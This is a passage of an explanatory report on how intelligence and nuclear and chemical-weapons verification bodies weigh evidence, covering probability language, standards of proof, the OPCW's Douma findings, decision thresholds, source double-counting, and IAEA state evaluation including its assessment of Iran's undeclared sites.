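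Experiments with readers have shown the same problem. Heuer describes one in which 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They often gave very different figures for the same phrase. David Budescu and colleagues later tested phrases from climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than intended, and printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. Putting a number in the sentence is therefore much better than relying on a definition in an annex.

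Some analysts resist the ICD 203 scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief considers it restrictive and cumbersome, and writes that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, adding that this means less than 30% of the time. "Quite unlikely" is not one of the directive's terms, and the sentence is clear because of the added number, which covers all or part of three of the directive's ranges.

ODNI separates the likelihood of an event from confidence, which reflects how good the basis for the judgment is. Analysts may not state both in one sentence, because readers could interpret "low confidence that it is likely" in very different ways.

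Critics reply that likelihood and confidence can't be fully independent. A 99% probability leaves hardly any room for error, so "low confidence" in it makes little sense. For the workshop, analysts could avoid the problem by reporting how far the 25% estimate moves when they leave out one item of evidence at a time, which would tell an auditor more than "low confidence" does.

### Reasonable grounds to believe

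A standard of proof is the degree of confidence an institution requires before it states a finding. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts often require only that a claim be more likely true than not. International investigators commonly use "reasonable grounds to believe".

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, applies this standard in Syria. Its Fact-Finding Mission established whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In June 2018, the member states instructed the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators as well, and the Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. In the team's third report, the OPCW (2023) explains reasonable grounds as "a sufficient and reliable body of information", without attaching a percentage.

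The team cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make final findings of non-compliance, as its head explained in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* (Oñate, 2023). Courts decide criminal responsibility, and the OPCW's member states make the final findings on compliance.

The first report, from the OPCW (2020), shows how the standard limits what investigators can state. It covered three attacks in March 2017. The team argued that operations of such strategic importance take place only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it did not have enough evidence of who had ordered what to draw a definitive conclusion about the specific chain of command.

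The report said there were "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings and did not claim certainty. A hostile critique, which the United Nations (2020) circulated as an official document, correctly argued that this wording showed that the investigators had been unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion. A more serious problem is that nobody has stated how strong evidence must be to count as reasonable grounds, so two readers can agree on all the evidence and still disagree on whether it is enough.

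### Douma: the first report and the leak

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the besieged town of Douma near Damascus, news spread of a chemical attack on two apartment buildings. One building had a yellow gas cylinder on a rooftop balcony, and the other had one on a bed. Syria and Russia maintained that armed groups and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support.

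The Fact-Finding Mission could not visit the buildings until two weeks later. Its report of March 2019 used different wording for claims of different strength, as the OPCW later summarised:

| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon | "Reasonable grounds" |
| The chemical contained reactive chlorine | Stated without a qualifier |
| It was molecular chlorine, the gas | "Likely" |
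| The two cylinders were the source | "Possible" |

In May 2019, an internal "Engineering Assessment" by an OPCW employee leaked. It concluded that both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The mission's report had not mentioned the assessment. The OPCW's director general replied that the document pointed towards who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he had passed it to the new team. In early 2020, after an inquiry into the leak, he said that he stood by the report and that the assessment's author had not belonged to the mission. Critics dispute the claim about the author.

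The OPCW did not publish a detailed technical answer until January 2023. An evidence bundle would have included the dissenting analysis from the start, with the reasons for rejecting it. Whatever the merits of that analysis, leaving it out of the report made it easier for critics to claim that the OPCW was hiding something.

### Douma: the answer to the engineering assessment

The assessment simulated dropping the rooftop cylinder from at least 500 metres. From that height, it should have gone right through the concrete. It had not, so the author concluded that somebody had probably put it in an existing hole. The experts consulted by the OPCW raised an undercutting defeater when they objected that the 500 metres had no justification. In their view, the calculation showed only that the cylinder, if dropped, must have fallen from lower down.

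The team simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and found that a drop from about 175 metres could explain the damage at both buildings, so it matters whether a helicopter would have flown that low. Russia argued that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over settlements to avoid ground fire, and the team's first report had suggested that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the risk by day. The team answered that the Douma attack was after sunset and that flying below 1,000 metres was within the helicopters' technical specifications. This shows that the helicopters could have flown that low, but not that they did. Neither Syria nor Russia supplied flight data.

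The dispute about the other cylinder was partly about whether it could have fit through the hole in the roof. The hole was 166 cm long, and the assessment found no way for the deformed cylinder to fit through it with its valve intact. The OPCW's experts put the original length of the cylinder and its metal cradle at 167.5 cm, but estimated that the damaged assembly was only about 150 cm long. The cylinder also lay on a bed that was not under the hole, and the experts' explanation was that it had bounced off the floor. The report calls this explanation "conceivable", "possible" and "plausible" in different places, without indicating whether these words differ in meaning.

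The report adds that the bed was "as unlikely as any other location" in the room. This is a fair point about likelihood ratios, since an odd location counts against the air drop only if it would have been more probable under another explanation.

The chemical evidence against staging is stronger. Samples near the rooftop cylinder contained highly chlorinated compounds, while those from the street contained less chlorinated ones, as expected if gas had spread from the cylinder. Conifer wood in both buildings had the same chemical fingerprint. The team considered such a pattern extremely difficult, if not impossible, to fake, and ruled out household bleach and pesticides as the source. Placing the cylinders by hand would also have required carrying nearly 300 kg up several flights of stairs twice, unnoticed and under heavy shelling.

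The samples were not entirely independent, though. The Fact-Finding Mission collected nearly all of the 70 between 14 and 18 days after the attack. If someone had tampered with the buildings before then, additional laboratories would have reproduced the same false result. The team partly addressed this by reconstructing the chain of custody for a piece of concrete that a third party had taken on 8 April, and then analysing it.

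### Douma: from the cylinders to the Syrian air force

Showing that the cylinders fell from a helicopter does not establish whose helicopter it was. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and about 19:40. During that time, flight observers recorded at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters over Douma. Of seven airbases within range, only Dumayr was active at the time, and helicopters of the same type took off from there at times that fitted the flight to the town.

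Russia also flew this type of helicopter in the offensive. The team had no conclusive information that anyone other than the Syrian air force operated the helicopters over Douma that evening, and it had previously documented Syrian helicopters dropping similar cylinders on two other towns. This step is therefore weaker than the chemical argument, because it relies partly on a lack of contrary evidence and partly on past behaviour.

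The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof had killed 43 named people. It examined staging as one of four scenarios and found no reliable evidence for it.

The report is unusually open about evidence that did not meet the standard. At least two sources whom the team considered credible told it that a Syrian general had requested chlorine munitions for that evening, but the team did not rely on this because it could not corroborate it sufficiently. Syria had ignored the team's requests and announced in 2021 that the cylinders had been destroyed, but Oñate told the Security Council that the team drew no inference from the lack of cooperation. A prosecutor might have given both more weight. By printing the material it set aside, the OPCW let readers see roughly how strong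 evidence had to be for the team to rely on it.

An auditor could still find mistakes. The report's findings refer to a "low vertical velocity" at the building with the bed, but its analysis puts that velocity at 50 to 60 metres per second. The findings should presumably say low *horizontal* velocity. The error does not affect the conclusion, but someone who read only the findings would get the vertical velocity wrong.

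The team has kept the same wording since. In January 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita in 2016, as The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026) reports. That brought the total to five reports on seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). Syria's government had changed in December 2024, and the new authorities helped the investigators.

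The consequences remained a political decision. In 2021, the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. In July 2026, they restored its voting rights because of a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). They could do this without changing the findings about past attacks.

The US State Department words its annual findings on other countries' treaty compliance as verdicts. In its 2024 report on the chemical weapons treaty, it certified that Syria was in non-compliance, but for China it stated only that the United States could not certify compliance. That wording could mean that the evidence of a violation is strong or that there is too little evidence either way. A government can word its own position like this, but an auditor would want to know which it meant.

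### The probability at which to act

How strong the evidence must be depends on what someone intends to do with it. Suppose an agency has to choose between acting on a suspicion and not acting. If it acts and the suspicion is false, it pays the cost of a false alarm. If it does not act and the suspicion is true, it pays the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple model. With *p* as the probability that the suspicion is true, the expected costs are:

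cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

cost of not acting = p × cost of a miss

Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In the workshop case, the agency might first consider asking for more access. The friction from a needless request counts as a loss of 1, and missing a secret conversion plant counts as a loss of 4. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, so a 25% chance of secret conversion justifies the request. The expected loss is 0.75 with the request and 1.00 without it.

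Declaring a breach requires stronger evidence. A false accusation could damage the agency's reputation and end the state's cooperation, so the agency might rate its harm at 9. It might rate the harm of holding back at only 1, because it can keep investigating and declare the breach later. The threshold is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, and 25% is far too low. Even if the supplier's document proved to be a forgery and the probability of secret conversion rose to 74%, the agency should still not declare a breach.

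The familiar legal standards fit the same formula. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the civil courts' "more likely than not". The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

Only the ratio of the losses matters, but people can disagree about it as much as about the evidence. If the loss from a miss is 2 instead of 4, the threshold for requesting access rises to 0.33 and the request is no longer justified. The member states, rather than the analysts, should choose the losses. If a bundle states the probability and the threshold separately, a critic can accept one and dispute the other. Separating them also makes it harder for an analyst who fears or wants a war to adjust the probability to get the decision they prefer.

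### One source counted many times

A probability far above the threshold can still be wrong if several reports have the same origin. The standard example is the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq that US agencies issued in October 2002, five months before the invasion. It stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more. After the invasion, inspectors found neither.

Most of the information about the mobile plants came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named "Curveball". German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to the Americans, who turned it into about a hundred reports but were not allowed to question him themselves. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made the story up, and he admitted it in 2011. The estimate also drew on a report from a defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as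 a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn the report.

A simplified calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose analysts start with a 20% chance that the mobile plants exist, or odds of 1 to 4. They also give a 20% chance that the source is a fabricator who would claim the plants exist in any case. Otherwise, he is honest and well informed, and would report them if and only if they were real. His claim is certain if the plants exist and has a 20% chance if they do not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The odds rise to 5 to 4, or about 56%.

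If analysts receive four reports and treat them as four such sources, they multiply by 5 four times. The odds become 625 to 4, or more than 99%. But if all four reports come from the same man, the correct figure is still 56%, however many reports there are, because a fabricator can repeat his story as often as he likes. Checking the man would help more. If an interview reduced the chance of fabrication to 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the probability about 83%.

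The Admiralty code offers little protection against counting one source twice. A report gets a 1 if other sources confirm it, and two reports from different intelligence services look like confirmation even when both began with Curveball. Analysts therefore need to trace each report to the person who made the original claim, and count people rather than reports. This can be difficult because services often hide a source's identity even from their allies.

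When analysts cannot establish whether reports share an origin, they can calculate the probability under each assumption and compare both results with the threshold. In this example, 56% and 99% both exceed the 20% threshold for requesting access, so the agency can request it without settling the question. Only 99% exceeds the 90% threshold for declaring a breach, so the agency would first have to find out how many separate sources it has.

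## How the IAEA judges a state as a whole

Counting independent sources is hard even for one claim about mobile weapons plants. The IAEA has to assess all the safeguards-relevant information it holds about a state, and it does so again every year for each state with a safeguards agreement. It calls this continuing assessment state evaluation.

State evaluation is part of the "state-level concept", the practice of planning and assessing safeguards for a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) traces the concept to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency wrote its first state evaluation report in 1995 and drew its first broader conclusion in 1999.

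When the Board received the 2013 report, several member states asked for more detail. Agency staff held six technical meetings with them and produced a much longer account, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The agency restricted its distribution, but it has since become public, and the IAEA still referred to it in a 2025 report to its General Conference. It covers procedures rather than cases, so it is good evidence of how the agency intends to work but weaker evidence of the results.

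### Three kinds of information

The agency sorts what it collects into three types: information from the state itself, results of the agency's own activities, and everything else, such as scientific papers, satellite images and tips from other governments. In 2014, the IAEA gave these approximate yearly totals for the reports it received:

| Reports received per year, as of 2014 | Approximate number |
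|---|---|
| Entries in nuclear material accounting reports | 700,000 |
| Declarations under additional protocols | 2,100 |
| Reports from states whose agreements cover only specified items | 150 |
| Reports under a voluntary scheme, mainly on exports and imports | 150 |
| Reports of refused enquiries about nuclear-related purchases | 150 |
| Reports on neptunium and americium, two other elements of possible weapons use | 10 |

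Almost all of these entries concern declared material, to which the ledger arithmetic applies. Information that might point to an undeclared plant is much scarcer. For every 4,700 accounting entries, for example, the agency received about one report of a refused enquiry, in which a supplier turned down someone trying to buy nuclear-related goods.

The agency's own activities include inspections, measurements, sampling and camera recording. Xinhua reported that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, and Elbalad News reported that they took place at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations.

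For the third type, the agency in 2014 subscribed to news and science databases and had contracts with about 20 suppliers of satellite images. Governments also pass on intelligence about other states. The IAEA described this intelligence as a very small but sometimes important part of its information. Some of it had proved accurate when checked, and some had lacked credibility, such as the forged documents on uranium from Niger.

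### Checking items against each other

Staff with the relevant expertise have to validate each item of information before an evaluation can use it. They assess its accuracy, quality, internal consistency, and consistency with other records. One simple check is transfer matching, which compares the sender's and receiver's reports of a shipment. If one plant reports shipping 12 containers of uranium and another plant in the same state reports receiving 11, somebody has to explain the missing container. It may still be in transit, someone may have diverted it, or a clerk may have mistyped a number. The agency matches shipments between countries in the same way, using the exporter's and importer's reports.

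Matching works because two parties record the same event separately. It fails if both leave the event out, or if there is no second party, as when a state mines uranium and sends it to its own secret plant.

The agency also compares what two states declare about joint research. If one state lists a project on uranium chemistry with a partner abroad, the partner's declaration should list it too.

The agency also checks states' declarations against its worldwide directory of radiotherapy centres, which lists their equipment. Some radiotherapy machines use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, as shielding because it is very dense. If the directory lists such a machine in a state that reports no depleted uranium, the two records may conflict. The most likely explanation is that nobody thought of a hospital machine as nuclear material, but the discrepancy still shows that the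 state's accounting can miss things. The check is valuable because the directory was compiled for medical purposes, so its errors are unlikely to coincide with errors in the state's declaration. The agency similarly compares declared stocks with states' reports to its database of trafficking and other incidents.

Analysts check measurements similarly, comparing the inspectors' measurements and laboratory results with the state's figures, which can reveal a consistent bias. They also estimate the operator's measurement errors separately from the inspectors'. For swipe samples, they use computer models to check whether the particles fit the nuclear processes that the state declared at that location. If the particles do not fit, staff look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination between samples, and raise the result with the state where appropriate. In the workshop case,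 the agency would therefore routinely test the laboratory mix-up (H3).

For a scientific article, staff consider whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws, and whether the work is relevant to safeguards. If they decide it is not relevant, nobody evaluates it further.

### The evaluation group and the consistency analysis

Every state with a safeguards agreement has its own state evaluation group in the agency's Department of Safeguards. A country officer leads the group, whose members have expertise suited to the state, for example in the kind of reactor or fuel plant it operates. In the consistency analysis, the group compares the state's declarations with each other, with inspection results and with all other information.

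In the workshop case, this wider view could supply evidence that could not be found at the workshop. Secret conversion (H1) requires uranium concentrate, so the group could compare the output of the state's mines with its declared stocks and exports, and check whether another country had reported selling concentrate to the state. A gap of several tonnes would fit secret conversion much better than contaminated equipment (H2). The group could also look for papers on conversion chemistry by people connected to the workshop, and ask whether the country that exported the second-hand machine had any record of it.

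Finding no discrepancies is weak evidence of compliance, because a state with something to hide will try to make its declarations agree. Suppose that an honest state has a 30% chance of showing an unexplained discrepancy in a given year, since honest states also make mistakes, and that a state with a hidden plant has a 60% chance. If analysts start with a 10% probability that the state has a hidden plant, a year without discrepancies lowers it to about 6%, and a year with one raises it to about 18%. Several years without discrepancies would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but a cover story that worked last year will probably work again.

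The IAEA said that the groups use "structured processes and Departmental methodologies" to reduce individual bias, and that members receive training in collaborative analysis. It did not name the methods, which matters because the experiments on ACH showed that a structured technique does not guarantee better judgments.

### Raising a discrepancy with the state

The agency calls information that does not fit "anomalies, questions and inconsistencies", and it must address all of them before it draws a conclusion. Examples include an arithmetic error in a stock report, a building that appears in a satellite image but not on the state's site map, and a published experiment with nuclear material that the state never listed.

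When a tip comes from a third party, the agency always approaches the state first. It may write to ask for an explanation or send inspectors. In states with an additional protocol, it can also use "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit locations beyond the usual inspection points. If the state's information remains inadequate, a comprehensive agreement allows the agency to conduct a special inspection. According to the IAEA, these steps resolve the concern in most cases.

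Asking the state first is fair and usually efficient, because most discrepancies are mistakes that the state can correct in a letter. But it also warns a state that has something to hide. In the workshop case, someone removed the soil (E4) after inspectors had asked for access. Analysts can reduce this risk by ordering satellite images and searching trade records before they contact the state.

### From the group's report to the yearly conclusion

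The group presents its consistency analysis and proposed conclusion in a state evaluation report, which then goes through several reviews. The table also shows who can read the result at each stage.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| State evaluation report | The evaluation group | Staff who need it for their work |
| Divisional review and clearance | The operations division for that state, then its director | Staff who need it for their work |
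| Departmental review | A committee and its subcommittee, and a separate quality-assurance section | Staff who need it for their work |
| Safeguards Implementation Report | The director general, after considering the committee's recommendations | The Board of Governors |
| Safeguards Statement | The agency, with the Board's authorisation | The public |

Each layer of review gives someone a chance to notice a weak step in the reasoning, and the quality-assurance section reports to the head of the department rather than to the division that wrote the report. However, everyone who reads the full reasoning works for the agency. The Board receives the findings for all states together in one annual report.

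For 2025, the process led to these conclusions, according to Elbalad News:

| States' situation in 2025 | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation of undeclared activities continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
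| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement covering specified items, such as India's and Pakistan's | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful activities |
| Five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Original protocol for small holdings | 11 | None |

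Iran is a separate case and completes the total of 190. The last row had 15 states in 2024, four of which have since amended their protocols. The IAEA explains that the original text of these protocols suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify it.

The EU (2026) noted in a June statement to the Board that the agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine. Inspectors could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material because of conditions outside the country's control, but they found no indication of a proliferation concern. A state can therefore miss the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The agency also has to reconfirm the conclusion every year for states that already have it.

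The agency can inspect states with the broader conclusion less often and less intensively, under arrangements it calls integrated safeguards. In 2014, 53 of these states were under such arrangements. According to the IAEA, they held 75% of all safeguarded material but accounted for only about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2% of the material and took more than 20% of the budget. This comparison exaggerates the savings, because small programmes have fixed costs too. The broader conclusion also affects how much evidence inspectors collect afterwards. If that conclusion is wrong, fewer inspections could make the mistake harder to discover, although unannounced and randomised visits partly offset this risk.

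### Deciding how much checking is enough

A conclusion requires a "sufficient level" of activities. To decide what is sufficient in a state with a comprehensive agreement, the agency uses acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways in which that state could obtain nuclear material suitable for a weapon, and break each path down into steps. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path to plutonium would have four steps:

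| Step | Where it would happen | What the agency tries to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium | Declared conversion plant | Diversion of declared material |
| Make the uranium into targets for the reactor | Undeclared site | Undeclared manufacture of targets |
| Irradiate the targets to produce plutonium | Declared research reactor | Misuse of the reactor |
| Separate the plutonium chemically | Undeclared site | Undeclared reprocessing |

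The state has to complete all four steps, so the agency can expose the attempt by detecting any one of them. Each additional step therefore gives the agency another chance of detection, unlike in an argument, where each additional essential step adds doubt. Leaving aside the two undeclared sites, if inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting the diversion and an independent 50% chance of detecting the misuse of the reactor, they would miss both 25% of the time. But if the state already had a secret stock of uranium, it could skip the diversion, and the chance of missing the attempt would rise to 50%.

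Analysts then give priority to steps that involve material someone could readily turn into a weapon, steps that appear in several paths, and steps within the state's technical reach. They also consider how effectively the agency could detect each step. For every step they select measures, such as inspections, environmental samples or a review of the state's research publications. The resulting plan is called the state's "state-level approach", and an annual plan schedules the work.

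Any industrial country could eventually build almost anything, so analysts need a time limit. The criterion usually cited counts a path as plausible if the state could complete it within five years. For example, a hypothetical state might need three years to build a reactor and another three to build a reprocessing plant. The path would be excluded if the state built them one after the other, which would take at least six years, but could qualify if it built them at the same time, which could take less than five. The result therefore depends on an estimate of how the state would organise the work. The agency's 2014 account of path analysis does not include a time limit.

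The agency insists that path analysis involves no judgment about a state's intentions. Analysts would list the same paths for a close ally of the United States as for one of its rivals if both had the same plants and skills. This makes the analysis easier to defend as impartial. It also means that a listed path is not evidence that anyone is following it, and an auditor should object to any bundle that includes it as such evidence.

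### Where the numbers stop

At declared facilities, the IAEA sets a target probability of detecting a diversion, which is high (90%), medium (50%) or low (20%) depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. It also aims to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

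Sampling gives these percentages a precise meaning. Suppose that a store holds 100 sealed cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, the agency's threshold for a possible nuclear explosive, someone would have to empty four cans. If inspectors open *n* cans at random, and an empty can is always obvious, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (ways to choose *n* cans from the 96 full ones ÷ ways to choose *n* cans from all 100)

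| Target | Cans to open |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 20% | 6 |

Even the low target is useful if inspectors come back. Five independent visits, each with a 20% chance of detecting the missing plutonium, would detect it 67% of the time, provided the cans stayed empty and nobody moved them between visits.

The calculation requires a list of all the cans. Inspectors have no list of undeclared plants to sample from, and they do not know how often a satellite image or an environmental sample would reveal one. For this work, the IAEA says that the state-level approach specifies the level of activity only in "more general terms", with details in the annual plan. Its evaluators can establish whether the planned activities suited the objective, whether staff carried them out, and whether they did so properly, but they have no detection probability to compare the result with.

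This gap limits what the broader conclusion can convey. In the earlier example of a hidden site, an unsuccessful search that was 80% effective reduced a 10% suspicion to about 2%. If the search were only 20% effective, the suspicion would fall only to about 8%. The agency publishes no estimate of the suspicion or of the search's effectiveness, so an outsider cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The broader conclusion therefore states two findings in one sentence with the same assurance, although only one of them has measured targets.

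The agency could test parts of its search for undeclared activities by hiding traces of an imaginary plant in a copy of a state's file and counting how often an evaluation group noticed them. The traces might include an altered satellite image, two trade records and a scientific paper. The results would apply only to plants that leave similar traces, but they would give the Board some basis for comparing one year's search with another's. Inventing a percentage for undeclared activities would not help, because nobody could check it.

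### What the agency has said about AI

The agency's public statements about AI in this work are brief. *IAEA Unveils 2024 Annual Report* (Midgley, 2025), an announcement by the agency's press office, mentions AI applications in development for safeguards. At the November 2026 symposium, according to Xinhua, the head of the Department of Safeguards said that its changing environment was "challenging us to be more innovative". He highlighted progress including nuclear plants designed with safeguards in mind, training for states and new equipment for inspectors. These statements are too general to establish whether the agency uses a language model in state evaluation.

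Some steps of state evaluation suit AI much better than others. A program that matches 700,000 entries or marks new buildings on satellite images produces leads that a person can check one by one. False leads waste time and missed ones are dangerous, but staff can measure both on old cases. Using AI for the consistency analysis is riskier because that step combines many sources in one text. Hirsch and colleagues found far more errors in notes that combine sources than in verbatim excerpts.

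The agency's security rules would also restrict an AI analyst. In 2014, the Department of Safeguards ran a separate network from the rest of the agency and gave staff only the information their duties required. An AI analyst would need the same limits, so a system working on one state's file should not be able to open another's. Cross-checks between states would then need their own permission. The department already logs all activity on its systems, so auditors would have a record of every document the AI analyst opened.

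### The dispute over objectivity

Critics of the state-level concept object that a state cannot read the approach the IAEA has written for it, because the document is internal. The IAEA says its staff discuss the relevant parts with the state, especially those that affect inspections on its territory. Even so, the state may know that inspectors will visit its reactor more often without knowing which path led analysts to recommend this. If the analysts have misunderstood what one of its laboratories can do, the state may never be able to correct them.

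Full disclosure would also show a state that planned to cheat where the agency was paying least attention, because the approach ranks the steps by priority. A reasonable compromise might be to let the state check the facts about its plants and research while withholding the priorities. The agency already consults states about many of these facts.

A second dispute concerns judgment. The agency adjusts its work to six "state-specific factors":

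- the type of agreement and the latest conclusion
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the capabilities of its national or regional accounting system
- whether the agency can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the state's cooperation with the agency, and the agency's with it
- the agency's past experience in the state

Of the six factors, cooperation is the one a state might most easily suspect of being political. The IAEA says that all six are factual and that the list is complete. It defines cooperation by criteria such as whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get access and visas, and how readily the state answers questions. This definition largely addresses the worry that inspectors could punish a government for its foreign policy, but it does not settle how much weight a late report should have. Two groups could agree that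 a state had submitted three reports late and still disagree about whether to ask for more inspections. The agency has published no weights for the factors.

The IAEA relies mainly on uniform procedure to guard against such differences. It has guidance documents for path analysis and state-level approaches, trains its staff, and has a committee review every new approach. Staff also record departures from procedure and look for their causes, and auditors from outside the department periodically examine the process. These measures can show that every group followed the same steps, but not that two groups would reach the same conclusion from the same file. Sherman Kent's colleagues all approved the same text but disagreed widely about what it meant. The agency could measure the variation by giving a few files each year to a second group that has not seen the first group's report.

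The public learns very little about this. The yearly statement sorts states into categories and uses the same standard sentence for every state in a category, so a reader cannot tell an easy case from one that divided the evaluation group. The EU supports the state-level concept, but said in June 2026 that it looked forward to more information as the agency develops it.

The agency replies that it must protect confidential information. It holds details of nuclear plants, commercial secrets and other governments' intelligence, and the Board approved rules in 1997 to protect them. Staff sign an undertaking that still binds them after they leave. These are strong reasons not to publish a state's file, but weaker reasons to withhold general information, such as which analytical methods the groups use, how often reviewers send a report back, or how many proposed conclusions they change. The agency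 could publish yearly totals for all states without identifying any of them.

### The auditor's questions inside the agency

The process is best at checking whether sources are genuine. Inspectors collect much of the evidence themselves, seal and number it, and have laboratories examine it. For documents from states and third parties, staff compare separate records of the same event. An auditor inside the agency could follow many of these checks, but an outside auditor would have to trust that they took place.

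The agency relies mainly on reviewers to check whether the evaluation describes its sources accurately. According to its 2014 account, groups must document the results of their consistency analysis, but the account does not mention a sourcing rule like the US directive ICD 206. A reviewer who has to search the file for the basis of each sentence will probably check fewer sentences. Adding exact citations to the internal report would not breach confidentiality, because its readers already have permission to see the file.

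An auditor can judge relevance more easily for the plan than for the conclusion. Path analysis links each inspection or sample to a particular step it is supposed to detect, so the auditor can see what each activity is for. The consistency analysis does not link evidence to rival explanations in this way. A scientific paper, for example, may be consistent with everything the state has declared and equally consistent with a hidden plant. The group could correct this by noting beside each important item how likely that item would be if the state were concealing something.

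Omissions are the hardest to find here as well. The same group writes the state-level approach, draws up the annual plan, evaluates the results and proposes the conclusion. If the group dismisses a path as implausible at the start, inspectors may never collect the evidence that would show the group was wrong, and later reviewers will read a complete and orderly report about the other paths. The agency registers and stores the information it collects and processes, so a second group could at least re-examine the items the first set aside. That group would also need authority to request samples or images that nobody had planned to take.

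## The IAEA's assessment of Iran's undeclared sites, step by step

The agency keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential, but outsiders can study one of its judgments on Iran in unusual detail. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), usually cited as GOV/2025/25, covers four places that Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, sent the 22-page report to the Board on 31 May 2025, and Iran answered it almost paragraph by paragraph three days later. Readers can use the two documents to analyze a real compliance judgment in the same way as the invented workshop.

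### How the agency presented earlier evidence

An Iranian exile group revealed undeclared nuclear facilities in August 2002, and the IAEA's Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Whether Iran had also worked on a weapon was harder to determine. In November 2011, the agency set out its evidence on this in an annex to a regular report, under twelve headings that ranged from procurement to fitting a warhead on a missile. The annex explained that the agency found the information credible overall because it came from more than ten member states, from Iran and from the agency's own work, and because it agreed on people, organisations and dates. Readers did not get the documents themselves, so they could not tell how many of those states had drawn on the same original source.

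The agency issued its final assessment in December 2015, as required by the nuclear agreement Iran had just concluded with six powers. The assessment went through the topics again, and for each one it summarised the earlier information, added what Iran had supplied since, and gave the agency's view. The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work later, but the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board then adopted a resolution that "closes the Board's consideration" of the matter.

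The agency raised new questions in 2019, after Israel obtained a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors visited three of the four sites in 2019 and 2020 and found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that somebody had processed the uranium.

### Three findings about different sites

GOV/2025/25 contains three main findings about the past. Each covers three sites, but not the same three.

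| Finding | Turquzabad | Varamin | Marivan | Lavisan-Shian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found processed uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No samples |
| The site belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s | No, Iran used it for storage later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities there | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

It is easy to mix up which sites each finding covers. UN News (2025) summarised Grossi's speech to the Board by naming the sites in the first row and then applying the other two findings to "these three locations". A reader would wrongly conclude that Turquzabad had belonged to the programme and that the agency had accused Iran of hiding nuclear material at Marivan. The Board's resolution correctly names the sites in the third row.

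### Varamin and Turquzabad: the plant and the warehouse

Varamin is the closest real counterpart to the invented workshop. Iran says the site extracted sodium sulphate, a common industrial salt, until 2004, when the work stopped being profitable. The agency looked for traces of the salt and found none. Iran replied that the lack of traces does not prove that the extraction never took place. This is a fair point, since sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and inspectors arrived sixteen years later. A more serious problem for Iran is that salt extraction would not explain the uranium.

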